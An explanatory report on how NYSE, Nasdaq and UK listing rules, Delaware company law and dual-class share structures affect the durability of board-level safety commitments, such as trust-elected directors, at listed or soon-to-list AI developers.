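# Stock exchange rules and safety governance at listed AI companies

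## What listing changes, and who sets the rules

A stock exchange listing admits a company's shares to trading on an exchange such as the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), Nasdaq or the London Stock Exchange. Before it lists, a company can largely choose its shareholders, such as founders, employees, venture funds and business partners. Afterwards, anyone with a brokerage account can buy and sell its shares without its permission. In return for access to public investors' money, the company accepts rules on disclosure, voting rights and the make-up of its board.

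A few companies that build artificial intelligence have more than money at stake in stock exchange rules. A trust elects most of the directors of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and a non-profit foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. These arrangements are safety commitments, meaning board-level rules or powers intended to make a company accept costs in order to reduce the risks from its AI. The trust and the foundation are mission guardians, meaning they can put the company's mission ahead of profit and do not answer to investors in the ordinary way. Listing might erode a safety commitment, making it easier to drop or ignore, or entrench it, making it harder to remove.

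As of early December 2026, two large AI developers have listed, both on Nasdaq. SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company that owns the AI developer xAI, began trading on 12 June (Gioino, 2026) under the control of its founder, Elon Musk. On 18 November, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had priced 980 million shares at $83 each, about $81 billion in total, to begin trading the next day. OpenAI has not listed. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a 2026 listing (Ma, 2026), and its president, Greg Brockman, has since said that it expects to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026). A short EconoTimes (2026) item narrows that to the first half of the year but names no source.

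### How an offering works

Most companies reach an exchange through an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of their shares to the public. In the United States, a company must register the offering with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, before selling shares, unless it has an exemption. The SEC's *Updated Investor Bulletin*, a staff guide for the public, describes the steps. The company files a registration statement, typically on Form S-1. Most of the form is the prospectus, which describes the business, its risks and the rights attached to the shares. SEC staff comment on the draft, the company revises it, and the staff then issue an order declaring the statement effective. The company sets the price with advice from its underwriters, the investment banks that sell the shares. From then on, it must publish quarterly and annual accounts.

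Anthropic had filed a confidential draft by early June, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*. Its public Form S-1 is dated 26 October, and the SEC issued its order on 18 November.

SEC staff review whether a company's disclosure is complete and follows the rules, not whether the investment or the company's governance is any good. An unusual governance structure passes review if the prospectus describes it properly. The cover page of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a "novel capital and corporate governance structure" and states that no regulator has approved or disapproved of the shares. Any questions the staff asked about that structure are still private. The SEC posts its comment letters no sooner than 20 business days after the order declaring a registration statement effective, which for Anthropic means mid-December at the earliest.

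An offering does not by itself give the new shareholders control, and a company can come out of a listing with fewer people able to overrule its founders than before. Companies commonly rewrite their charter (the certificate of incorporation, which sets a US company's purpose, share classes and voting rights) just before the sale, while the old investors still hold the votes. Anthropic timed the issue of a special founders' share for just before its offering closed. Some old constraints may also lapse. Venture investors in private companies usually hold preferred shares that carry vetoes and board seats, and these shares normally convert to ordinary shares at the IPO.

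### Who elects directors, and who can remove them

Shareholders do not run the company. Under Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, which governs Anthropic, OpenAI and most large US companies, the business is "managed by or under the direction of a board of directors" unless the statute or the charter provides otherwise. The board typically appoints the chief executive, who runs the company day to day, and can dismiss that person. This is the main reason board seats matter to people who care about a company's mission.

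Ordinary shares carry one vote each, and their holders elect directors at an annual meeting. Delaware lets a company leave up to thirteen months between meetings. *Doubling Down on Plain Language* (2017), a law article on director removal, explains that the whole board stands for election every time unless the company has staggered its directors' terms. A company with staggered terms splits its directors into two or three groups and puts one group up for election each year, so a hostile shareholder normally needs two annual meetings to win a majority of the board.

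Shareholders can also remove a director mid-term, with or without a reason, if the holders of a majority of all voting shares agree. In a company with 1,000 voting shares, removal takes 501 votes even if the holders of only 700 shares vote. Directors cannot remove one another. According to Mondaq, a legal publisher, the Delaware Court of Chancery restated that rule in a 2010 case, *Kurtz v. Holbrook*, and struck down a proposed bylaw to shrink the board.

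Companies have tried to give their directors more protection than this, and the same court has stopped them. Nutrisystem, a diet company, had a bylaw that required more than a simple majority to remove a director. The court held that it conflicted with the statute, and bylaws may not contradict the law or the charter (National Law Review, 2017). The case of Vaalco, an oil company, is more relevant to safety commitments because its charter, as well as its bylaws, allowed removal only "for cause", roughly meaning serious misconduct. Shareholders sued, and the court struck down both provisions, according to the law firm Morris James.

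A company that wants to protect safety-minded directors from removal must therefore use a device that the statute permits. One is staggered terms, which limit removal to cases of misconduct unless the charter says otherwise. The most important device for AI companies is a separate class of shares. A charter may give one class the right to elect particular directors, and only that class can then remove them without cause. A trust that holds such a class can keep its directors in office, barring misconduct, even if every other shareholder wants them removed.

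### The layers of rule

Which company law applies depends on where a company is incorporated, while listing standards, the conditions it must meet to have its shares traded, depend on the exchange. A Delaware company that listed in London would still elect and remove its directors under Delaware law.

| Layer | Who writes it | Who enforces it | What it mainly governs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company law (mostly Delaware's; in Britain the Companies Act 2006) | State legislature or Parliament | Shareholders, by suing | Directors' powers, elections and removal, charter changes |
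| US securities law | Congress and the SEC | The SEC, and investors by suing | Disclosure |
| NYSE and Nasdaq listing standards | The exchange, with the SEC's approval | The exchange, in the end by delisting | Voting rights, independent directors, board committees |
| UK Listing Rules | Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) | The FCA, by fines, suspension or cancellation | Eligibility, share classes, controlling shareholders |
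| Admission and Disclosure Standards | London Stock Exchange | The exchange | Admission to trading |
| UK Corporate Governance Code | Financial Reporting Council | Nobody directly: companies comply or explain | Board make-up and conduct |

No agency monitors compliance with Delaware company law, so a clause can stand for years if nobody has the money or motive to challenge it. Vaalco's clause stood until shareholders went to court. Exchanges can delist a company that breaks their rules, but they are slow to do so because delisting hurts the shareholders the rules are meant to protect. They normally send a notice and give the company time to comply. Exchanges also grant exemptions. Nasdaq exempts a "controlled company", one in which a single holder or group has more than half the votes for directors, from some of its rules on independent directors. Anthropic's prospectus describes Anthropic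 as a controlled company.

Britain divides the work differently. A company must satisfy the FCA to join the official list and, separately, the London Stock Exchange to have its shares traded there. The FCA rewrote the UK Listing Rules in July 2024, replacing the old "premium" and "standard" tiers with one main category for commercial companies. The Corporate Governance Code also applies, but a company may depart from its provisions, such as the one that at least half the board, excluding the chair, should be independent, if it explains why in its annual report. Investors then decide whether they accept the explanation.

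These layers determine what form a safety commitment can take and who can undo it, but none of them requires a company to have one.

### How hard each kind of commitment is to change

Within a company, the statute overrides the charter, the charter overrides the bylaws, and board resolutions and company policies rank below all three. Safety commitments appear at every level, and most of the difference in how firm they are comes from the level at which they are made.

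Terms in the charter are the hardest to change. In Delaware, the board must adopt a resolution proposing the amendment, and a majority of the voting shares must then approve it. If the amendment would harm the special rights of one class of shares, that class also votes separately. The process can be quick. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Roven v. Cotter* (1988), Citadel's board recommended an amendment on 5 May that would have made every director removable without cause, and scheduled the shareholder vote for 23 June, seven weeks later. Charter terms are protected because both the board and the shareholders must agree to change them, so the protection is weaker when one shareholder controls the vote and also has influence over the board. In that case, a separate class vote provides much more protection than the general vote.

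A trust's or foundation's power over board seats usually rests on the charter too, so it is about as hard to take away. It ranks a step lower because it can weaken without any amendment. New trustees may care less about the mission, or the same trustees may pick directors who care less. Other shareholders may also be able to override it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic's founders and employees, acting together, can overrule its trust. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, reports that the OpenAI foundation's authority to appoint and remove every director of the company also appears in a memorandum with California's attorney general. The company would therefore have to satisfy more than its shareholders to remove that authority.

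Board committees are easier to undo. The board creates a committee by resolution, delegates as much of its own authority as it chooses within limits, and can generally withdraw that authority the same way. Delaware law also bars committees from changing the bylaws or approving matters that the statute reserves for a shareholder vote. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is harder to undo than most. It sits within the non-profit, and the California memorandum gives it authority to halt a model's release, so the company's own board cannot simply dissolve it.

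Published policies rank lowest among a company's rules. Management or the board can rewrite them without asking shareholders, and printing one in a prospectus does not raise its rank. Google put "Don't be evil" in its 2004 prospectus, but the words were never legally binding, according to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press story. Under securities law, a listed company that misdescribes its policy to investors can face a lawsuit, but it remains free to change the policy and describe the new one.

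The decisions most people associate with AI safety tend to be made at this lowest level. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its published policy on dangerous capabilities, an internal group assesses each model and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or a delegate then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic's prospectus does not make clear who has the final say on releasing a model. Kevin Frazier, a University of Texas law scholar he interviewed, had seen no explicit requirement that the matter go to the board. The charter determines who picks the directors, and the directors can replace a chief executive who releases the wrong model, but that remedy is drastic and comes only after the release.

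### Two tests

Asking two questions gives a better idea of whether a commitment will last than the ranking alone. The first, the removal test, is which people could remove the commitment after listing and how many votes they would need. The second, the pressure test, is what new pressure listing puts on the people responsible for keeping it.

Legal powers may be worth little to directors whose staff and investors have turned on them, as OpenAI's board found in November 2023. The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on the 17th. Four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, Altman was back and most of the directors behind the dismissal were on their way out. The board had the same legal powers throughout. The episode is weaker evidence about safety than people often claim, since an independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about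 safety, had prompted the dismissal.

OpenAI had no listed shares at the time either, so this kind of pressure can arise without a stock exchange. Listing adds a share price, which everyone can watch and which sets much of the staff's wealth. Axios suggested in June that some investors might discount Anthropic's stock because the company is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' financial interests. Any such discount would be visible every trading day. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test would come if and when the public benefit "becomes costly".

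But listing also removes some pressure. Anthropic itself sold about 956 million of the shares in its offering, for roughly $79 billion before fees. It keeps that money even if the buyers later dislike its decisions and sell their shares to someone else. A handful of large backers can pressure a private company's board by withholding the next round of funding, but they have less influence once the company can raise money from the whole market, at least while its share price holds up.

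The two tests give different results most clearly when founders keep most of the votes. Outside shareholders cannot vote them out, so a falling share price threatens their wealth but not their position, and they can keep an expensive safety commitment if they believe in it. The SEC warns investors in its bulletin that unequal votes can make it "more difficult, if not impossible" for public shareholders to influence a company. Public shareholders who want to keep the commitment therefore have just as little power to stop the founders from dropping it.

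## Shares with unequal votes on the three exchanges

Founders usually keep most of the votes by issuing multi-class shares, which are classes of shares in one company with different voting rights. A dual-class company has two such classes. Typically in the US, the public buys Class A shares with one vote each and insiders hold Class B shares with ten. Both classes normally have the same claim on profits. The NYSE, Nasdaq and London all allow companies to have multi-class shares when they go public. Their rules differ mainly in who may hold the extra votes and how long those votes last.

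### How small a stake keeps control

Suppose insiders hold a fraction e of a company's shares, all of them with ten votes, and the public holds the rest with one vote each. The insiders' portion of the vote is then

10e / (10e + 1 − e)

When some shares carry ten votes and the rest carry one, holders of the ten-vote shares have 81% of the votes (3/3.7) with 30% of the equity, and 71% with 20%. If e is their fraction of the equity, they have exactly half the votes when 10e = 1 − e, or e = 1/11, so any stake above about 9.1% gives them a majority. With k votes per share, the threshold is 1/(k + 1), which is about 4.8% for twenty-vote shares.

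Shares with extra votes usually carry ten each, and twenty is on the high side, according to Renaissance Capital, a research firm that follows IPOs. StubHub, a ticket marketplace, gave its high-vote shares 100 votes each, so their holders can have half the votes while owning just under 1% of the company. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, sold the public non-voting shares in 2017, so its insiders' control did not depend on how much of the company they owned.

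A company can also use the formula to work out how much stock it can sell before its founders lose control. If insiders own 30 ten-vote shares out of 100, they have 300 votes, and the company can issue another 230 one-vote shares, more than tripling the total, before the other shareholders together have as many votes. This gives an AI developer that pays for computing power by selling shares a lot of room. At SpaceX, Elon Musk has about 42% of the economic interest and more than 80% of the votes, according to *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*, a survey of the research by Adams and Ferreira (2026). Anthropic's founders don't face this limit, because the single share they own jointly carries a fixed 50.1% of the vote however much stock the company issues, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

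### From refusal to a shared American rule

The NYSE refused to list shares with unequal votes for about sixty years. In 1925 Dodge Brothers, a car maker, proposed selling non-voting stock to the public while the investment group Dillon Read kept the voting stock. William Ripley, a Harvard economist, called non-voting stock the "crowning infamy" among the devices for disenfranchising investors, as IFLR's *The revival of dual class shares* recounts. After public protests the exchange began turning such companies away, and this practice became a policy of one share, one vote. Rival markets were less strict, and in September 1986 the NYSE (1986) asked the SEC for permission to relax its own rule.

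The SEC was more worried about companies that had already listed, some of which were issuing new kinds of stock that reduced existing shareholders' voting power. In 1988 it adopted Rule 19c-4, which told the exchanges not to list a company that took any action with the effect of "nullifying, restricting or disparately reducing" the votes of existing common shares, as quoted in LegalFix's *Governing certain listing or authorization determinations by national securities exchanges and associations*. The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, sued. In *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (1990), the federal appeals court in Washington struck down the rule because the SEC had exceeded its powers under the section of the statute it had relied on.

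The court did not object to exchanges writing such a rule themselves, and SEC chairmen kept encouraging them to. The NYSE, Nasdaq and the American Stock Exchange settled on a common text, which the SEC's *Order Granting Approval to Rule Changes* (1994) approved that December. It survives as section 313 of the NYSE's Listed Company Manual and as Nasdaq's Rule 5640 and its accompanying interpretive material.

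### Free at the offering, restricted afterwards

Under both rules, the voting rights of existing public shareholders "cannot be disparately reduced or restricted through any corporate action or issuance". A company that has not yet listed has no public shareholders, so it can give its insiders as many votes as it likes. A company that goes public with only one-vote shares cannot later add a class with ten votes per share, but one that already has such a class when it lists can generally issue more of those shares, for example to raise capital or as employee stock options.

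Among other things, the rules bar a listed company from introducing time-phased voting, in which shares gain votes the longer someone holds them, or capped voting, which limits how many votes a large holder can cast. The company also may not offer to swap shareholders' ordinary shares for shares with fewer votes and, for example, a better dividend. It may, however, create a new class with fewer votes and sell it for cash, because the buyers know about the reduced votes when they buy.

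Tesla has a single class of shares, and its board wanted Musk to have 25% of the votes. Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, explained on LexBlog that Nasdaq's rule prevented the company from giving him the votes without also giving him the stock that went with them.

An AI company that wants its founders or a mission guardian to have extra votes therefore needs to create them before it lists. OpenAI still has time to do so. If a listed company with ordinary shares wanted to give a safety trust more votes, the exchange would probably refuse, even if the company's intentions were good. For example, a published NYSE ruling from 1999 concerned a company with a class of 30-vote shares. The company wanted to pay for acquisitions with one-vote stock, which would have diluted its controlling shareholder, who had about 56% of the vote. To keep him above half, it proposed to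 swap some of his one-vote shares for new 30-vote ones. The exchange did not doubt the company's business reasons, but it refused because the purpose of the new shares was to entrench him. He could still buy high-vote shares in the market.

Shareholder approval does not necessarily help either. In a 1998 case, a company planned to ask both classes of shareholders, voting together and separately, to let holders of its 20-vote shares convert them into one-vote shares, which traded at a higher price. The exchange refused because ordinary investors would have had a reason to convert and the control person might not, so his share of the vote would have gradually risen. In 2010 the NYSE accepted a similar exchange offer after the controlling shareholder promised to keep his share of the vote at its existing 76%.

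A company in financial distress can sometimes give a rescuer enhanced votes, and the SEC told the exchanges in its order to weigh each case flexibly. Companies also test the limits of the rules. Lipton described a proposal by Clearway Energy, an NYSE-listed power company, to convert its one-vote shares into shares with a hundredth of a vote and use a voting trust to hold its controller's voting power at 55%. A pension fund sued because the trust would also have let the controller sell stock while keeping 55% of the votes. Clearway changed the plan, and the fund dropped its claims.

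Foreign companies get an easier ride, since both exchanges accept any voting structure that the company's home-country law does not prohibit.

Neither rule limits who may hold high-vote shares, how many votes they carry, how long they last or what the holders may vote on. In 1994, the Houston Firemen's Relief and Retirement Fund asked for a maximum voting ratio of ten to one and for the low-vote class to elect a quarter of the board. It also wanted low-vote holders to help elect the other directors whenever the high-vote class fell below 12.5% of the equity. At that level, ten-vote shares still carry 59% of the vote. The SEC replied that people who invest in a dual-class company know and accept its structure.

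### London limits the holders

London accepted these shares much later. Until December 2021, the FCA kept shares with extra votes, which it calls weighted voting rights shares, out of the premium tier, where most large British companies listed. That year's reform let directors hold them on tight conditions, including a cap of twenty votes a share and, according to the law firm RPC's summary *New UK Listing Rules* (2024), a five-year limit. According to *Dual class shares*, an article on the reform, the shares were "rather unpopular" in London and it was unclear whether the change would alter this. The July 2024 rewrite of the rules removed the vote cap altogether and lifted the time limit for individuals.

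The FCA's current *UKLR 5.4 Constitutional arrangements* (2024) lets a company issue weighted shares only to people who were its directors, employees, investors or shareholders when it first applied to list, to vehicles that exist solely for them, or to a state that controls the company. Holders can transfer the extra votes only to their own vehicles, so a founder cannot sell them or leave them to an heir. For investors and shareholders that are not individuals, such as venture funds, the extra votes expire ten years after the company first lists.

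That last condition is awkward for safety commitments. A founder who believes in the company's mission can keep weighted votes for life, but an independent trust or foundation set up to guard that mission would lose its weighted votes after ten years, because it is not a person and does not exist for one person's benefit. The FCA can relax the conditions in exceptional circumstances, and gives the example of a special share that protects the national interest. A government might plausibly get such a waiver for a safety share, but a private trust seems less likely to get one.

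Weighted votes also do not count on every resolution. The FCA's *UKLR 6 Equity shares (commercial companies)* (2024) reserves some decisions for holders of the listed shares. Reed Smith's *UK equity capital markets*, another law firm's guide, lists delisting, employee share schemes, dilutive share issues and some buybacks as examples. On most other resolutions, including the election of directors, the extra votes count in full. If there is a controlling shareholder, the independent shareholders must separately approve each independent director. If they reject a candidate, the company can hold a second vote from 90 days later, in which the controller's weighted votes are enough to elect that candidate.

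Britain also has a different threshold for changing a company's constitution. A British company needs 75% of the votes cast to change its articles of association, the counterpart of an American charter. If everyone votes, insiders with ten-vote shares can block a change with about 3.2% of the equity and need about 23% to pass one on their own. Founders could therefore protect a safety clause in the articles long after they had lost the power to elect the board.

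In April 2026 the FCA closed what looks like a drafting gap. The conditions had applied to "specified" weighted voting shares, which the glossary defined as shares that met the conditions. Read literally, the rule did not cover shares that broke them. The FCA's *UK Listing Rules (Miscellaneous Amendments) Instrument 2026* (2026) deleted "specified", so the conditions now apply to any weighted voting shares in a company in the main category.

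| | NYSE, section 313 | Nasdaq, Rule 5640 | London, UKLR 5.4 and 6.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the offering | Any classes, any ratio of votes | Same as NYSE | Any ratio, but only for eligible holders |
| After listing | No new class with more votes; no cutting of existing holders' votes; more shares of an existing high-vote class usually allowed | Same as NYSE | Weighted shares only for people eligible when the company first applied to list; equal votes within each listed class |
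| Who may hold extra votes | Anyone | Anyone | Directors, employees, investors and shareholders at first listing, their own vehicles, and a controlling state |
| Sunset | None | None | Ten years for funds, companies and other non-human investors; none for individuals or a controlling state |
| Where extra votes do not count | No restriction | No restriction | Delisting, change of listing category, some share issues and buybacks, employee share schemes |

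### Whether founder control pays

Dual-class listings, in which some shares carry more votes than others, have become more common in the US. Ritter's *Initial Public Offerings* (2026) counts 961 dual-class companies among 9,343 US offerings from 1980 to 2025, or 10%. In 2025 alone there were 37 out of 90, or 41%, including 15 of the 31 technology companies. Adams and Ferreira found about 35% for 2025 in a narrower sample. By market value, dual-class companies made up close to 95% of newly listed technology companies that year.

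One hypothesis for unequal votes is that founders can bargain for more control when investors have plenty of money and few companies to put it into (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *The Rise of Dual-Class Stock IPOs*, 2021). That fits AI well enough, but it doesn't address whether investors end up worse off.

Dual-class companies have not, on average, performed worse than single-class ones over their first three years of trading. Ritter compared returns from the end of the first day's trading with those of similar listed companies. Dual-class companies lagged by 1.9 percentage points and single-class ones by 9.7. Among technology companies, the dual-class group beat its comparators by 18.6 points, while the single-class group trailed by 2.4. The gap should not be read as the effect of the votes, because a few huge successes can pull up an average and the founders of the most sought-after companies are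 also best placed to demand extra votes.

Three years is also too short to test the main objection. In *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017), the law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel accepted that a founder's control may be valuable at the IPO but argued that this value is likely to fade. The founder's skills become outdated, the business changes, and a controller who has sold shares bears a smaller part of the losses from bad decisions. Such a controller has little reason to give up the extra votes, because he would lose control and receive only a small part of the resulting gain in the company's value.

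*The Life Cycle of Dual-Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2024) is the most direct test. It matched 563 dual-class companies that listed between 1980 and 2019 with single-class companies of similar industry, size and profitability that had listed within two years of them. It compared their Tobin's q, which is roughly a company's market value divided by the book value of its assets. At the end of the IPO year, q averaged 3.20 for the dual-class companies and 2.81 for their matches, a premium of 14%. The premium lasted through the sixth year and became a discount of about 0.2 in q from the seventh.

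Two further details support the Bebchuk and Kastiel account. Only companies with founder-managers under 49 had the premium at the start, and the later discount was concentrated in companies where the gap between insiders' votes and their economic stake had widened. The average gap grew from 15 to 23 percentage points over eight years as insiders sold shares. Only about 18% of the dual-class companies merged their classes within nine years. The premium would probably fade somewhat in any group of companies that were unusually popular when they listed, whatever their share structure, but that does not explain why the discount was concentrated in companies where the gap had widened.

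Hyunseob Kim and Roni Michaely reached a similar conclusion with a different method in *The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares* (2019). They followed 920 dual-class companies from 1971 to 2015 and measured how share prices moved when a company announced a change in its voting structure. According to Adams and Ferreira's account of the results, merging the two classes into one raised the price by 4.4% at mature companies and had no effect at young ones. Adopting unequal votes raised the price by about 3.5% at young companies and lowered it at mature ones. Companies choose when to make such changes, so this is not an experiment either, but lasting differences between companies affect price reactions to announcements less than they affect comparisons of valuations.

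Older studies fit these findings less well. Smart, Thirumalai and Zutter (2008), also in the survey, examined 2,622 offerings from the 1990s and found that dual-class companies traded at a discount from the first day and in each of the five years studied. The dual-class companies of that decade included few founder-led technology firms and many spun off by larger companies, which may account for the difference. Adams and Ferreira consider the evidence on value inconclusive, which seems right for the overall effect. The evidence that any benefit shrinks as companies age is stronger, but it is still correlational.

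### The defenders' reply and the sunset proposals

Defenders of unequal votes point out that nobody has to buy the shares. If investors understand the structure, they pay less for the shares, and the founders bear the cost when they sell. Gompers, Ishii and Metrick (2010) found no reliable abnormal returns on dual-class companies between 1995 and 2002, which they took as a sign that the price already reflected the structure. Defenders also argue that a ban would keep founders from listing or lead them to raise less money from the public.

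Unequal votes can also make a company easier to take over, according to an argument that Adams and Ferreira take from theoretical work by Ferreira, Ornelas and Turner (2015). The buyer of a single-class company has to acquire a controlling block of equity from an incumbent who knows better what it is worth and may hold out for too much. When control sits in a small number of high-vote shares, less equity has to change hands and a deal is easier. Adams and Ferreira's own data are at least consistent with founders being less entrenched than critics of extra votes assume. Chief executives in office at the IPO did not stay longer on average at dual-class companies, though founders there were somewhat more likely to be in charge after seven years (75% against 67%).

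This reply has both good and bad implications for safety commitments. A commitment that depends on the founders' votes is at risk if those votes can easily be sold. London addresses this by making the extra votes lapse on transfer. In the United States, whether they lapse depends on the company's charter.

Many charters contain a sunset clause, which ends special voting rights after a set time or event. About two-thirds of the companies in Kim and Michaely's data have one, mostly triggered when the shares are transferred or the holder's stake falls below a set level. The number of companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of US shares, that adopted sunset clauses rose between 2015 and 2022, according to ISS Corporate Solutions' *Dual Class Share Structures*. Critics consider these triggers too weak because a founder who keeps enough stock may never set them off. Only 15% of the companies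 that listed between 1994 and 2015 had merged their share classes by the end of that period.

Bebchuk and Kastiel proposed a fixed term, such as ten or fifteen years, after which the extra votes would end unless shareholders unconnected with the controller voted to extend them. Cremers and colleagues also favour a time limit, set no earlier than seven years after the IPO. BlackRock and Canada Pension Plan Investments accept unequal votes in some circumstances as a temporary arrangement, according to Manifest, which reports on shareholder voting. These proposals and investor views don't bind companies listed in New York, and London's rewritten rules moved away from time limits for founders.

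A fixed expiry date for unequal votes ends good control as well as bad, and a controller may behave worse as the date approaches. A shareholder vote on extension helps preserve good control if the voters care about the right things. At an AI company, outside shareholders might have to decide whether founders who have been turning down profitable but risky products should keep control, after going without those profits themselves. The valuation studies are little help here, because an expensive safety commitment that works as intended could lower Tobin's q just as bad management would.

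## Letting a trust choose directors of a listed company

A trust can control a board without the ten-vote shares that founders use. It needs only the right to fill particular seats, usually through a special share that pays no dividend and carries no other vote. The trust that elects most of Anthropic's directors holds shares of this kind, called Class T. Regulators wrote the relevant listing rules mainly with preferred shareholders, parent companies and venture funds in mind. A trust can still elect most of a board on the NYSE and Nasdaq if its right to do so exists before the offering. It probably can in London too, but the rules there are unclear on several points.

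### Independent directors in New York

The NYSE and Nasdaq both require a majority of directors to be independent. Section 303A of the NYSE's Listed Company Manual also requires three committees made up entirely of independent directors, for nominations, executive pay and audit. Nasdaq's Rule 5605 is similar, but lets independent directors choose nominees by a vote among themselves instead of forming a committee. A newly public company on the NYSE needs one independent member on each committee at about the time it lists, and a majority of independent members on each within 90 days. It has a year to make the committees fully independent and to reach an independent majority on the board.

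An NYSE company's board can call a director independent only if it decides that the director has no material relationship with the company. Regardless of the board's judgment, a director is not independent if the company employed them in the past three years, or paid them more than $120,000 in any twelve months of that period for anything other than board service. A director is also not independent if they currently work for a business whose dealings with the company exceeded the greater of $1 million or 2% of that business's revenue in any of the past three years.

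These independence tests concern a director's ties to the company and its executives. According to the NYSE's commentary, "the concern is independence from management", so even a large shareholding does not by itself disqualify a director. Being chosen by a trust does not disqualify a director either. If a trust elects four of a company's seven directors and picks outsiders with no ties to the business, those four make up the independent majority, and executives can take the other three seats.

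Payments to the trust or its trustees could affect whether a director counts as independent. A trustee who is paid more than $120,000 a year by the company for work as a trustee and then joins the board probably fails the test. The NYSE is more lenient about charitable donations, which a foundation may depend on. It does not count them as business payments, but the company must disclose large donations to a charity that one of its independent directors runs. The board must also consider charitable ties when it decides whether a relationship is material.

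### The exception for nomination rights

A trust that picks directors itself bypasses the nominating committee, whose job is to select the candidates for the next annual meeting or recommend them to the board. The NYSE's commentary makes an exception when a company is "legally required by contract or otherwise" to let third parties nominate directors, so the choice of those directors need not go through the committee. Its examples are shareholder agreements, management agreements, and preferred shareholders' rights to board seats when the company misses dividends. None of these resembles a safety trust, but "or otherwise" is broad enough to include a right in the charter, which is where preferred shareholders usually get theirs. The exception doesn't limit how many directors a third party may choose.

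Nasdaq makes the same exception when a third party has the legal right to nominate a director, but the company must still meet the rules on who sits on its committees. Both exchanges therefore exempt the way a trust picks directors, but the directors it picks still count in deciding whether the company meets the independence requirements. If a trust filled its four seats with the company's own researchers, the company would break those requirements unless another exemption applied.

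An NYSE company whose trust chooses some of its directors still needs a nominating committee for the remaining seats. The committee drafts governance guidelines and oversees the evaluation of the board and management, so it is useful for the trust's directors to serve on it.

### The controlled-company exemption

On both exchanges, a company is controlled if "an individual, a group or another company" holds "more than 50% of the voting power for the election of directors". Under Nasdaq's interpretive material, shareholders count as a group only if they have publicly filed a notice that they are acting together, such as the SEC's Schedule 13D. Both exchanges excuse a controlled company from having a majority of independent directors and independent nominating and pay committees. The reasoning is that a majority shareholder could choose the whole board anyway. The company must disclose that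 it is using the exemption, and on Nasdaq its independent directors must still hold meetings without management.

The definition fits poorly when different holders elect different directors. Suppose that in the seven-seat company the trust alone elects four directors, and founders have 50.1% of the votes for the other three. Neither has more than half the votes for every director, and the definition includes no method for combining separate elections. It is also unclear whether a trust is an individual, a group or a company. Anthropic, whose votes are split in this way, nevertheless described itself as a controlled company in the prospectus it filed when it applied to list on Nasdaq.

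A trust that chooses outsiders does not need the exemption. Founders gain more from it, because they can fill the seats they control with executives and put those executives on the committee that sets pay. The exemption also removes a safeguard, since the exchange will not require an independent majority if the trustees lose interest in the mission and choose company insiders.

The exemption ends when the company is no longer controlled, for example because the founders' special voting rights lapse. On the NYSE, the company must then have at least one independent director on each of its nominating and pay committees immediately, and a majority on each within 90 days. Within a year, both committees must be fully independent and the board must have an independent majority. This change would be much easier if the trust's directors already met the independence tests.

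A foreign company listed in New York, such as a British AI developer, could generally follow its home country's practice on board independence and nominations instead of the exchange's rules if the SEC classed it as a foreign private issuer. It would still need an audit committee that meets the SEC's rule.

### The audit committee has no such exemption

The audit committee oversees a company's accounts and its outside auditor. SEC Rule 10A-3, adopted in 2003 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires every member to be an independent director, even at controlled companies. The rule is stricter than the exchanges' general independence test because members may not accept any consulting, advisory or other compensatory fee from the company apart from their board pay. They also may not be "affiliated persons", roughly meaning people who control the company or hold certain positions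 in an organisation that does.

A trust that elects most of a board probably counts as controlling the company, even if it owns none of its profits. The SEC has a safe harbour for holders who are not executives and own no more than 10% of any class of voting shares, but the trust usually falls outside it because it owns all of its own class. An outsider whom the trust picks can still join the audit committee, because being chosen by a controlling holder does not make someone its affiliate. A trustee who takes a board seat has a weaker case for joining the committee.

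The rule also exempts someone who sits on the boards of both the listed company and its affiliate and is otherwise independent of each. This exemption fits a foundation with a board of directors, such as OpenAI's, fairly well, but it is less certain that a trust's trustees would count as a board. The safest course for a trust is to choose non-trustees for the audit committee, which has at least three members on both exchanges.

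Newly public companies can phase in this committee too. The NYSE requires one independent member by the listing date, a majority within 90 days of the registration statement taking effect, and full independence within a year of it taking effect. A trust therefore needs suitable people early, even if it gains its right to a board majority in stages.

### Before the offering and after it

An exchange that accepts a trust's share issued before a public offering may treat the same kind of share as a breach of its voting policy if the company issues it afterwards, because it would then reduce the voting power of public shareholders. For example, if ordinary shareholders elect all seven directors and the company then gives a trust the right to choose four of them, shareholders still have one vote per share, but their votes decide only three seats.

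Nasdaq's rule refers to voting rights, not specifically to board seats, but staff have applied it to both. They generally expect an investor's right to name directors to be roughly proportionate to its stake and to shrink if the stake does. By that standard, a trust with no economic stake would get no seats. Under the interpretive material, staff are to be flexible and to weigh the economics of a transaction against the votes it grants. A company could therefore ask for an exception on safety grounds, but no published part of the policy gives weight to such grounds.

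The NYSE's section 313 has the same basic wording, so the NYSE could object to a new trust share for the same reason. It is less clear whether the NYSE would compare board seats with an investor's stake, as Nasdaq does.

A company might also have to hold a shareholder vote. Securities Law Blog's *Nasdaq And NYSE MKT Voting Rights Rules* (2019) explains that Nasdaq requires shareholder approval before a company issues securities in connection with a change of control, and that this requirement interacts with the voting policy. Shareholder approval would not necessarily satisfy the voting policy, as the NYSE's 1998 ruling showed.

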